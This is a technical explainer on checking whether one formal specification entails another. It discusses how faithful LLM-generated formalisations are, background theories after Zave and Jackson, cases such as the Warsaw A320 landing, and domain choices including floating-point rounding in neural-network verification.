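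A "yes" can carry over to the texts even if each formal version is faithful in only one direction. If F1 entails F2, the conclusion holds for the texts when everything T1 allows satisfies F1 and T2 allows everything that satisfies F2. Any behaviour T1 allows then satisfies F1, so it satisfies F2, so T2 allows it. The "yes" therefore still holds if F1 is weaker than T1 or F2 is stronger than T2. It can be false if F1 rules out something T1 allows, or if F2 allows something T2 rules out.

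A "no" answer reverses these requirements. It means the solver has found a behaviour that satisfies F1 and violates F2, but the result applies to the texts only if T1 allows that behaviour and T2 forbids it.

The sentence "The agent must not refund more than 100 without a manager's approval" leaves open whether approval an hour after the payment counts. A formula that allows approval at any time is weaker than one that requires it beforehand. Someone who wants a trustworthy "yes" should use the weaker formula if the sentence comes from T1 and the stronger one if it comes from T2, so that the answer holds on either reading.

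Words that occur in both texts are a less obvious source of error. If two policies forbid "harmful" advice, using one symbol, harmful, for both is also a vocabulary mapping, and it assumes that the word means the same thing in each policy. If "harmful" covers risky but legal investment tips in T2 but not in T1, the solver can return "yes" although T1 allows advice that T2 forbids.

### How faithful are generated formalisations?

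Language models can now write the formulas, and several studies from 2026 measure how well they do it for robot and program specifications. These specifications are usually more precise than a behaviour policy, so the results are at best an indirect guide to how well anyone could formalise such a policy.

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, April 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three robot scenarios: coffee delivery, transport guided by a user, and a factory line. The researchers wrote 71 requirements by hand, judged 52 of them verifiable and wrote 72 reference queries for UPPAAL, a tool that estimates the probability that a property holds. Gemini then translated the verifiable requirements into 72 queries, of which 69 compiled but only 25 (34.7%) matched the reference text exactly.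 A language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, which raised the total to 56 (77.8%).

Exact matching is too strict, since it rejects "B and A" where the reference has "A and B". It is harder to say whether 77.8% is too generous, because the researchers told the judge to tolerate small differences in time bounds and did not measure how often it was right. Such differences matter for entailment. "The robot arrives within 60 seconds" entails "the robot arrives within 65 seconds", but not the reverse, so a judge that treats the two as equivalent misses a difference that an entailment check is meant to detect.

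The judge also accepted queries that expressed the same event in different terms. A reference query might check the robot's coordinates while the generated one checks whether its navigation action has finished. These are equivalent only if the action finishes exactly when the robot arrives, which depends on how the robot works and can't be established by logic alone. In the factory scenario, where such alternatives were common, the judge accepted 32 of the 34 queries, although only 7 matched the reference exactly.

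The 77.8% also measures only translation, because Tagliaferro and colleagues gave the model their own handwritten requirements to translate. When the model had to extract requirements from the scenario descriptions itself, it missed 28 of the 71. It tended to leave out strict conditions, such as guarantees that a task would finish, and to add plausible ones that weren't in the text, such as a safe following distance. Omitting a condition makes a formula too weak and inventing one makes it too strong, so the check may return a false "yes" if the entailed specification is missing a condition or the entailing one has an extra.

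A solver or proof assistant could replace the judge by proving that the generated specification and the reference entail each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why this is less decisive than it sounds in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They wrote specifications by hand in the language of the proof assistant Rocq for the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and had six language models write their own. They then asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover among the six, for proofs that Rocq could check.

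They argue that a proof accepted by Rocq shows that a statement is true, because Rocq rejects every attempted proof of a false one. The model finds a proof of a true statement only with some probability, which depends on the difficulty. If it fails, the statement may be false, or it may be true but the model could not prove it.

For 29 problems, both a human specification and a generated one had passed the earlier tests. Gemini proved the two equivalent in 9 cases, only one direction of the equivalence in 3, and neither direction in 17. The researchers checked the 3 one-way cases by hand and found all of them equivalent. So at least 12 of the 29 pairs are equivalent, and the other 17 are unresolved. Treating every missing proof as a sign of non-equivalence would have given a count of 9. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger prover would presumably settle more of the 17.

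Yang and colleagues prefer to test specifications on individual cases. For each problem they used an average of about 756 correct input-output pairs and 10 incorrect ones, which they made by putting bugs into the reference program. A good specification accepts the correct pairs and rejects the incorrect ones. By this measure Gemini produced acceptable specifications for 46 of the 164 problems (28%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 2. Even in this test, a good specification can fail because the prover is too weak. Only 50 of the 164 human specifications passed all their correct cases. Some specifications that were too permissive may also have passed, because they did not require a proof when the language model judged that a specification rejected an incorrect pair.

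### Comparing preconditions and postconditions separately

*Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares preconditions separately from postconditions, which are promises about the output, because strengthening a precondition weakens a specification. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, and a benchmark of 125 Java programs with 173 human-written pairs of preconditions and postconditions. A generated pair counts as complete if its precondition is at least as weak as the human-written one and its postcondition is at least as strong.

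For example, a reference specification for refunds might cover orders up to 30 days old and promise a payment of at most 50. A generated pair that covers only 14 days and allows 100 is worse on both counts, and the tool labels it "incomplete". A pair that covers 60 days and allows 100 is better on coverage but worse on the payment limit, and the tool labels it "undecidable".

The comparison uncovers faults that ordinary verification misses. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier generator called SpecGen produced 107 pairs that passed verification against the program, but only 41 were complete; 37 were incomplete and 29 undecidable. One generated postcondition required only that the result lie between the smallest and largest integers Java can represent, which is true of every integer result. Path2Spec has the language model write a specification for each path through the program and then merges them.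 With GPT-5, it produced complete specifications for 114 of the 173 pairs, compared with 78 for SpecGen using the same model.

"Undecidable" is an unfortunate label because Huang and colleagues use it both for genuine trade-offs and for cases where Z3 could not handle a construct. With GPT-5, 32 of Path2Spec's pairs had this label, and the total does not separate the two kinds.

Checking preconditions and postconditions separately can also be too strict. Suppose the reference specification has the precondition x ≥ 0 and the postcondition result = x, while a generated specification allows any x and has the postcondition result = |x|. Anything that satisfies the generated specification also satisfies the reference, because |x| = x when x ≥ 0. But a separate check of the postconditions fails, because result = |x| does not imply result = x when x is −3. The check should compare the postconditions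 only on inputs that meet the reference's precondition.

### When the program is wrong

A language model that sees both a requirement and a program may copy the program's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured this using 1,403 human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, for 500 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C.

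A faithful specification should fail verification against an incorrect program, because the program does not meet the requirement. Most of the well-formed specifications did fail, including 694 of GPT-5.5's 727. But a specification can also fail because it is wrong or because the proof is too hard. Wang and colleagues looked for specifications that failed because the program was incorrect, and found them for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs: 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 24.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 24.3% for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

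A smaller group of specifications passed verification even though the program was wrong. Some were too weak to expose the bug. Others, which the study calls "misled", described the buggy behaviour as if it were the requirement. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models (27 to 6 for GPT-5.5). They are harder to notice because they can be as detailed and precise as correct ones.

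The classification is approximate. It relies on running each specification against at most 40 test cases, and when people classified 150 specifications for comparison, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of them complex, and the researchers counted none of these as faithful, so the true rate of faithful specifications for GPT-5.5 may be well above 26%. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

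One of their examples shows that faithfulness and ease of proof can conflict. The requirement defines a growing diamond of cells recursively, with each diamond adding all the cells adjacent to the previous one. The program uses a direct formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a recursive definition closer to the text, and the verifier could not prove that the formula agreed with this definition, even though the program was correct.

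### Errors in specifications by experts

Human authors make mistakes of the same kinds. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, tested 14 specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Six came from real open-source systems that already had complete proofs, among them an AWS encryption library, a file server and a blockchain protocol. The researchers found ten errors in these six, at least one in each, and the developers confirmed them. The researchers chose which systems to search for errors, so the study does not show how common such errors are.

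A specification for a sorting procedure shows the typical fault. It requires the output to be in ascending order but does not relate the output to the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The AWS library's top-level specification for encryption had a similar gap. A program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied it, though the actual program appeared to be correct. If a specification like this takes F2's place on the right of an entailment, a "yes" means very little, because almost anything entails it.

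In the blockchain protocol, the specification of the attacker had three errors that concealed one another. It was too restrictive in one respect and too permissive in two others, yet the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers corrected the restriction, the proof failed, and they found a concrete attack.

IronSpec uses entailment to look for such faults. It makes one small change to a specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and checks whether the original entails the altered version (or the reverse, if the change is to a precondition). If so, the existing proof also covers the altered version, and the tool discards the change. Otherwise, the tool repeats the system's full proof with the altered specification. If the proof still succeeds, the original allows some behaviour that the altered version forbids and the program never shows. A developer can then decide whether the original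 was meant to allow it. In the file server, this led to the discovery that the specifications of two operations would have accepted a program that always returned an error.

The tool compares whole specifications rather than just the altered clause, because the clause may be the antecedent of an implication, where strengthening it can weaken the whole specification. Across all 14 specifications, 61 alterations passed every automatic check. Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of these to be false alarms because the specification was deliberately weaker than the program.

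## Fixing the background theory

Suppose the shop's agent pays refunds in euros, while the finance department sets its limits in dollars. Let S1 and S2 now stand for these two rules:

S1: refund → e ≤ 90

S2: refund → d ≤ 100

Here e is the refund in euros and d is the same refund in dollars. Arithmetic alone does not settle whether S1 entails S2, because it does not relate e to d. A solver will return a counterexample such as e = 10 and d = 5,000. The comparison also needs the equation d = r × e, where r is the number of dollars per euro, and the value of r.

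Both facts belong in the background theory, T. S1 entails S2 relative to T when every model of T that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2. The solver now searches for a model of "T and S1 and not S2". Fixing T is one way of fixing a collection K of models, where K contains exactly the models of T.

With r fixed at 1.08, the search is short.

1. "Not S2" requires a refund with d above 100.
2. S1 then requires e to be at most 90.
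3. T makes d equal to 1.08 × e, which is at most 97.20.

No number is both above 100 and at most 97.20, so the entailment holds. If the exchange rate is 1.15 and both rules stay the same, the entailment fails, because a refund of 90 euros comes to 103.50 dollars.

If T contains the equation but no value for r, the solver can pick any value, and its first counterexample may be useless. For example, r = −1 and e = −200 satisfy S1 and make d equal to 200. Adding r > 0 to T rules out negative rates, but the solver may still return something like r = 2 and e = 60. It is more useful to ask which rates allow any counterexample. Since e is at most 90, d is at most 90r, so d can exceed 100 exactly when 90r does. A solver that can eliminate variables returns this condition as r > 10/9, or about 1.11. The finance department can then rely on S1 as long as a euro costs no more than about $1.11.

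### Mathematics, definitions and claims about the world

A background theory usually mixes three kinds of fact, and each can go wrong in its own way.

Arithmetic holds in every deployment, but the deployed software may not calculate the way the solver does. The solver uses exact numbers, while a payment tool rounds to the cent. At a rate of 1.11115 dollars per euro, a refund of 90 euros comes to 100.0035 dollars. In exact arithmetic this violates S2 and is a counterexample, but the tool would pay 100.00 dollars, which complies with S2.

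Definitions fix the meaning of a word or the format of data, as when a tool schema makes "amount" a number with two decimal places. Van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines* that a definition cannot be true or false, though someone still has to check that it is accurate and complete. A schema works as a definition only if something rejects data that do not fit it. If the tool accepts negative amounts despite a schema that forbids them, "amounts are never negative" is a false claim about the tool rather than a definition.

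The same formula can be a definition in one theory and a claim about the world in another. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes a widget warehouse. He defines the expected stock as the sum of all movements in and out, which only abbreviates that sum. The actual stock is the number of widgets a person would count on the shelves. Anyone who states that the two are equal is claiming that nobody steals widgets and that none evaporate.

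The equation d = r × e has the same ambiguity. It defines d if d is a ledger entry that the bookkeeping software computes from e, but it is a claim about how much the bank withdraws if d is the sum that leaves the finance department's dollar account. A 3% conversion fee would make that claim false. With that fee and a rate of 1.08, a refund of 90 euros would cost $100.12 and break S2.

Claims about the world also differ in how reliable they are. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that might fail, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°". He also defines expectations, which describe how people or other components should behave but which the machine cannot enforce. In the refund check, "the rate stays below 1.11" is a hypothesis about the euro, which the shop cannot influence, while "a clerk updates the rate every morning" is an expectation that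 the shop can make more likely to hold by training the clerk.

### Which facts a "yes" depends on

Adding a fact to T never destroys an entailment, because it can only shrink K, and an inclusion that holds for K still holds when K gets smaller. An entailment can be lost if the rules have defaults, like the email policies discussed earlier. Adding a fact can also create an entailment that didn't hold before.

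Notkin's *Requirements & Specification (B)* describes how researchers at the University of Washington checked a preliminary version of the TCAS II specification for consistency. TCAS II warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. The researchers found a counterexample that depended on a sudden reversal, from advice to climb faster to advice to descend faster, in the part that tracks the other aircraft. They had left the logic of that part out of their model, so the model allowed any behaviour there. Once they modelled a piece of the logic, the counterexample disappeared.

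In that case the added fact came from the specification itself. But an engineer who wants a "yes" can just as easily keep adding facts that only sound plausible until the check finds no more counterexamples. Anyone who relies on a "yes" therefore needs to know which facts in T it depends on, usually a small fraction of them.

Many solvers can list them. The user gives each statement a label, and when the solver finds that no model exists, it returns a set of labelled statements that already contradict one another without the rest. This set is an unsatisfiable core. Suppose the refund check has these labelled statements:

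- S1
- not S2
- F1: d = r × e
- F2: r = 1.08
- F3: the payment tool rejects unverified orders
- F4: each order receives at most one refund

The core consists of S1, the negation of S2, F1 and F2. The proof did not use F3 or F4, so the shop can drop either without repeating the check. Arithmetic does not appear in the core because it is built into the solver and has no label, so it is easy to forget that the payment tool rounds.

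The facts in a core are enough for a proof, but other facts might have been enough too. Suppose the shop adds F5, "r is between 0.90 and 1.10". S1, the negation of S2, F1 and F5 also contradict one another, since 90 euros then comes to at most 99 dollars. The solver may return either core. The one with F5 is more useful, because F2 stops being true whenever the rate moves. To find out whether the "yes" depends on F2, the user can delete F2 and run the check again. Solvers also do not always return the smallest possible core, so a core may include facts that the proof doesn't need.

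Sometimes S1 is missing from the core. If T contains "no refund exceeds 80 euros", then T alone entails S2 at a rate of 1.08 dollars per euro, because 80 euros is $86.40. The solver's "yes" is correct, but the solver would answer the same for any S1, including one that permits everything.

### The scheme of Zave and Jackson

Requirements engineers use entailment relative to a theory to connect a machine with the world around it. Pamela Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as control and refinement. Their work led to a framework, which they published in 1997 in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*.

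It has three parts. The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to be true of the environment. The specification S concerns only what the machine and the environment share, such as switches and sensors. The environment assertion E describes properties that the environment has whatever the machine does. Developers then have to show that

E, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that one can deduce what is on the right from what is on the left. In the terms used for refunds, E is the part of T that concerns the world, S is S1 and R is S2.

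Jackson illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. E contains two facts that fill the gap:

- The sensor is on when the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- A rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor switches off.

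S requires the machine to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor and takes 8 inches to stop, so it stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If worn brakes increased the stopping distance to 12 inches, the car would stop 3.75 inches too high, although the machine would still satisfy S.

Jackson insists that R must be deducible from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Asserting "if E and S, then R" is not enough, because unless that sentence is a logical truth, it is another claim about the environment. In the refund example, someone could add to T the sentence "if a refund is at most 90 euros, it is at most 100 dollars". The solver would immediately return "yes", with a core containing only S1, even though nobody has checked the new sentence, which is a claim about exchange rates.

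### The landing at Warsaw

Jackson's best-known example of a false E is the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The plane landed in heavy rain, braked too late and ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. In van Lamsweerde's retelling, the accident might have resulted from the assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when it is moving on the runway. This is false when the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water).

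The official accident report, hosted by the University of Bielefeld, shows that wheel rotation was only part of the problem. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and reverse thrust unlocked only when the left gear touched down, because they depended on compression of the landing gear's shock absorbers. Only the wheel brakes depended on wheel rotation, which had to correspond to a speed of 72 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

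For reverse thrust, a simplified version of the argument is:

R: (on_ground ∧ pilot_demand) → reverse_thrust

S: (both_compressed ∧ pilot_demand) → reverse_thrust

E: on_ground → both_compressed

E and S entail R, but E was false for nine seconds. *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook on O'Reilly, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system and that the braking software had met its specification.

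The designers also had to prevent reverse thrust in the air, where it is catastrophic. This requirement relies on the converse of E, "both_compressed → on_ground", and nothing in the report suggests that the converse failed at Warsaw. An "exactly when" statement in T therefore combines two claims, and one can be false while the other is true. Labelling them separately helps, because a core then shows which direction a proof used.

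Van Lamsweerde recommends looking for such errors by obstacle analysis, which means negating an assumption and searching for circumstances that would make the negation true. He applies this to a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the speed rises exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. The assumption fails if the speed rises when nobody has pressed the accelerator. Switching on the air conditioning can cause this, so the car may release its handbrake when the driver does not want to move. The remedy is to exclude that case from the release rule or to give the driver a separate button.

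### Two theories, or a new version of one

Specifications written by different people may come with different background theories. Suppose S1 was written for a rate r of 1.08 and S2 for a rate of 1.15. Putting both values into T would be a mistake, because r cannot have two values and a contradictory theory entails everything. It is better to run the check once under each theory. If both runs return "yes", it does not matter which rate is correct. Here one returns "yes" and the other "no", so someone has to find out the rate.

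Both groups may be right. Perhaps 1.08 is the rate the bookkeepers set for the month and 1.15 is the rate the card network charged this morning. T then needs a separate symbol for each rate, and the finance department has to decide which rate applies to the dollar amounts in S2.

Two failed missions to Mars show how such mismatches go undetected. Notkin attributes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a confusion between metric and English units. The specification was clear about the units, but a new programmer did not know or check. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because the software for the last 40 metres assumed that a variable would be in a particular state when it took over. The spring-loaded legs had bounced as they deployed, which left the variable in a different state, and the engine switched off too early. Both modules worked as specified, so checking each against its own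 specification would not have revealed the mismatch.

Theories also change after a check. Because added facts preserve entailments, much of the earlier work often survives.

| Change to T | Earlier "yes" | Earlier "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fact | still holds | check again |
| Remove a fact outside the core | still holds | still holds |
| Remove a fact in the core | check again | still holds |
| Replace a fact outside the core | still holds | check again |
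| Replace a fact in the core | check again | check again |

Van Lamsweerde makes the related point that maintaining specifications requires changing them when an assumption they depend on no longer holds. Cores can serve as a record of which results depend on which assumptions, if someone saves them.

Installing the system may make T out of date. Jackson requires E to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, which means predicting how people will react. A shop might find from last year's records that customers rarely make more than one claim per order, and add this to T. When customers learn that the agent pays small claims without argument, some may start splitting large claims into several small ones.

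Conversely, a specified property can become a background assumption. Verhoeff (2003), in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, quotes Jackson's remark that properties developers want become facts when the software is deployed, if all goes well. Once the refund agent reliably keeps to S1, another team may add "no refund exceeds 90 euros" to its background theory. If the shop later replaces the agent, that premise in the team's proofs is no longer justified, and the team may never hear about the change.

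### When the theory is false of the deployment

A "yes" relative to T is sound for the real class if every real case satisfies T. This is the carry-over rule, with the models of T as the checked class. Every real case actually only has to satisfy the facts in one core, so F3 and F4 can be false of the shop without affecting the answer.

A false fact in the core removes the guarantee, but it does not mean that every case violates S2. At a rate of 1.15 dollars per euro, refunds of up to 86.95 euros are still worth less than 100 dollars. If the agent always follows S1 and the core's facts fail for 2% of refunds, at most 2% of refunds can violate S2. Somebody has to estimate that percentage, and past exchange rates are an imperfect guide.

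It may be impossible to write a complete E for a system with machine-learned components. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, apply Jackson's scheme to such systems. They argue that developers train a network to classify tumours because nobody can fully describe how the features of a scan relate to those of a tumour. The developers have data instead of a complete E, and the finished system meets the requirement on only some of that data. For conventional software, Lavazza and Morasca treat a wrong E as a mistake that a good domain expert could in principle have avoided. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because of an inadequate description of its possible horizontal speeds.

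A refund agent falls between these cases. Nobody can list everything customers might write to it, but comparing S1 with S2 does not need such a list, since neither rule refers to the customer's words. The comparison would need one if S2 required the agent to refund only customers who are telling the truth.

When a fact about the world is too uncertain to assume, the developers can sometimes make the agent check it. They could change S1 to

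refund → (e ≤ 90 ∧ r ≤ 1.11)

so that the agent stops paying refunds when the euro becomes too expensive. The new rule entails S2 for any positive rate, and T no longer needs a forecast. But T must still contain the claim that the rate the agent reads is the rate the bank applies. Jackson describes a similar gap at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator on the control panel contributed to the accident of 1979. It showed that a valve was shut when the valve was open, because the indicator was connected to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve and not to the valve itself.

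## Fixing the domain

The domain is the set of objects or values over which the variables range. A background theory relates quantities to one another, for example by fixing the number of dollars per euro, but it may leave open which values they can take. Whoever sets up a check has to choose a domain, often just by declaring a variable as an integer or a real number, and that choice can change whether one specification entails the other.

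### Whole numbers, decimals and machine integers

Take two rules for the refund agent that look like the same rule:

S1: refund → amount < 101

S2: refund → amount ≤ 100

Over whole numbers, S1 entails S2 because no whole number lies between 100 and 101. Over decimals, it does not, and a refund of 100.50 is a counterexample. The right domain depends on whether the payment tool accepts cents. An engineer can also count in cents and keep using whole numbers, but then the limits become 10,100 and 10,000, and the solver finds a counterexample at 10,050 cents.

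Every whole number is also a real number, so the carry-over rule applies. Someone who doesn't know what the tool accepts can therefore run the check over the reals and trust a "yes".

A proof about every member of a domain carries over to a smaller domain only if the operations mean the same thing in both. "x + 1 is greater than x" is true of every integer, but many programs store integers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. In Java, adding 1 to that value gives −2,147,483,648. All 32-bit values are integers, but a proof about the integers may not hold for them because their addition is a different operation.

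The difference can make a spending limit fail. Let *spent* be the total the agent has paid so far, and assume that neither *spent* nor the amount is negative.

S1: refund → spent + amount ≤ 1,000

S2: refund → amount ≤ 1,000

Over the integers, S1 entails S2 because adding *spent* cannot make the amount smaller. In 32-bit arithmetic, if *spent* is 1 and the amount is 2,147,483,647, the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,648. This is below 1,000, so S1 is true and S2 is false. SMT solvers support both ordinary and fixed-width integers, and the user has to pick the kind the payment software uses.

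### Rounding in neural networks

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. SoftSign, a function used inside networks, divides x by |x| + 1. Over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating point it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at about x = 15.0000029.

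The cause is that floating-point numbers are twice as far apart between 16 and 32 as between 8 and 16. Adding 1 to 15.0000029 gives a sum just above 16 that lies between two of these numbers, and the computer rounds it up. The denominator then grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the quotient falls.

Errors of this size matter when a proof doesn't allow for them. A common specification for an image classifier is robustness, which requires that any image within a distance ε of a given image get the same class as that image. Robustness holds if "x is within ε of the given image" entails "the network gives x the same class", with the network as background theory. Verifiers typically treat the network as a function on real numbers.

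Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that would prove such a verifier wrong. They tested 32 pictures of handwritten digits and 32 small photographs on five implementations of the same kind of network, for 320 cases in total. For each picture, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier, MIPVerify, only just declared the network robust. They then took the nearby image that came closest to changing class and made tiny random changes to it. In 82 cases they found an image within ε that the implementation classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The count ranged from 8 to 32 of 64 across implementations, so whether a network is robust depends on the software that runs it as well as on its weights.

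They adjusted the brightness to the point where the verdict changes, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary pictures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, comes closer to measuring that rate by searching for counterexamples to the certificates of a different tool, which computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. The search found none for ordinary test images on three normally trained networks at the usual values of ε.

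Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the tool certified 9,549 of the 10,000 as robust, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. Someone who receives a network from a stranger therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than someone who trained the network themselves.

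The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, conclude that a proof about the real-valued network need not hold for the deployed one, whose precision and order of operations depend on its hardware and software. Neither the class of real-valued runs nor the class of floating-point runs contains the other, so under the carry-over rule neither a "yes" nor a "no" transfers automatically.

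A verifier can allow for rounding errors. The tool that Murray attacked certifies an image when the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, where L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. Murray's certifier requires a larger lead, enough to cover the worst rounding error at any image within ε. Under this stricter test, the share of certified test images fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier could not certify any images.

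Checking the program code itself would remove the gap, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code and got, on average, 11% correct verdicts and 3% incorrect ones. Murray says many leading network verifiers still assume real arithmetic.

Users can at least state the domain explicitly. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries to network verifiers, had no way to state a number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has each query declare a type, such as float64, for its inputs and outputs, and each type corresponds to a definite set of values. A result computed over the reals then no longer counts as an answer to a query about floats, though the declaration does not enable a solver to reason about floats.

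### Closed lists

Domains can also consist of things, such as the tools an agent may call. For example, an agent that handles complaints might have three tools: A sends an apology, B issues a voucher and C pays a refund.

S1: the agent uses neither A nor B.

S2: the agent uses C.

S1 entails S2 if A, B and C are the only tools and the agent must use at least one. Both conditions are necessary. If the shop adds a tool D that forwards the complaint to a person, a run that uses only D satisfies S1 and violates S2. If the agent may close a complaint without using any tool, a run with no tool calls also satisfies S1 and violates S2.

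If a specification names three tools, a solver can add a fourth unless the user closes the list. Most solvers have an enumerated type that closes the list and also makes its members distinct. Distinctness matters because "the agent used A and B" entails "the agent used two tools" only if A and B are different tools, which they are not if two teams have registered the same payment service under different names.

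As with the vouchers, an earlier "yes" still holds when the shop retires a tool, but the check needs repeating when the shop adds one. A policy writer can make the rule less sensitive to new tools by naming what is allowed. "Use only C" and "use neither A nor B" permit the same runs while A, B and C are the only tools, but if the shop adds D, only the first rule excludes it.

### Finite and infinite domains

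Sometimes the answer depends only on whether the domain is finite. Consider a group of agents that pass work to one another.

S1: every agent delegates to exactly one agent, and no two agents delegate to the same one.

S2: every agent has some agent that delegates to it.

With five agents, S1 requires five delegations to five different recipients, so every agent is a recipient. The same reasoning holds for any finite number of agents, so S1 entails S2 in every finite domain.

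The counting argument fails in an infinite domain. If the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each delegates to the next, then every agent delegates to exactly one other and no two share a recipient, but no agent delegates to agent 0. First-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", allows infinite domains, so S1 does not semantically entail S2.

A real organisation has finitely many agents, so this counterexample can't occur there. But no set of first-order axioms added to the background theory can rule out every infinite domain while allowing every finite one. An axiom can cap the number of agents, for example at 500. Without such a cap, the method of checking has to restrict the domain to finite ones.

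The infinite domain is sometimes the right one. Suppose each agent creates a successor and delegates to it, and the process never ends. At any moment the newest agent has not delegated yet, so S1 is false of the agents that exist. If the variables range over all the agents the process will ever create, S1 is true and S2 fails for the first agent. (Rules about the order of events involve a similar choice, between finite and infinite runs.)

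### Searching up to a bound

A tool can look for counterexamples by bounded search, which tries every model up to some size, such as four agents or sixteen tool calls. A counterexample it finds is genuine if its model can occur. If it finds none, a larger model could still be a counterexample.

For example, let S1 limit each refund to 5, and let S2 limit the total refunded in one run to 100. A search of runs with up to 20 refunds finds no counterexample, because the total is at most 100. But a run with 21 refunds of 5 totals 105, which satisfies S1 and violates S2.

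To turn an empty search into a proof, one needs to know how large the smallest counterexample could be. A small-model theorem provides this for sentences of a particular shape,

∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ φ

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and φ contains no further quantifiers. It may contain relations and constants (names for particular objects) but no function symbols. If such a sentence has a model at all, it has one with at most k + c elements, where c is the number of constants. (If k and c are both zero, one element is enough.)

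The proof reduces any model of the sentence, however large, to the k objects that make the "there is" part true and the c objects that the constants name. The "for every" part was true of all the objects, so it remains true of those left. Because φ has no function symbols, nothing in it refers to a discarded object.

An entailment check applies the theorem to "S1 and not S2". Negation turns "for every" into "there is" and the reverse, so S1 needs its existential quantifiers first and S2 needs its universal quantifiers first. These two rules qualify, with D(x, y) for "x delegates to y" and m for the main agent:

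S1: ∀u ∀v (D(u, v) → ¬D(v, u))

S2: ∀x ∀y ((D(m, x) ∧ D(x, y)) → D(m, y))

S1 forbids two agents to delegate to each other and, because u and v may be the same, forbids an agent to delegate to itself. S2 requires the main agent to delegate directly to anyone its own delegates use. "S1 and not S2" becomes

∃x ∃y ∀u ∀v ((D(u, v) → ¬D(v, u)) ∧ D(m, x) ∧ D(x, y) ∧ ¬D(m, y))

This has two existential variables and one constant, so if there is a counterexample, there is one with at most three agents.

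The smallest counterexample here needs all three agents, so a search that stopped at two would have missed it. No agent delegates to itself, so x is not m and y is not x. With only two agents, y would have to be m, and then m and x would delegate to each other, which S1 forbids. With three, the main agent can delegate to a researcher and the researcher to a programmer, without the main agent delegating to the programmer.

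Now add to S1 the rule that if u delegates to v and v to w, then u delegates to w. The new rule has only universal quantifiers, so the bound is still three. Three agents allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of delegation, and none of them is a counterexample. By the theorem, the stronger S1 entails S2 for any number of agents, even infinitely many. (In this case one can also see it directly, because S2 is a special case of the new rule.)

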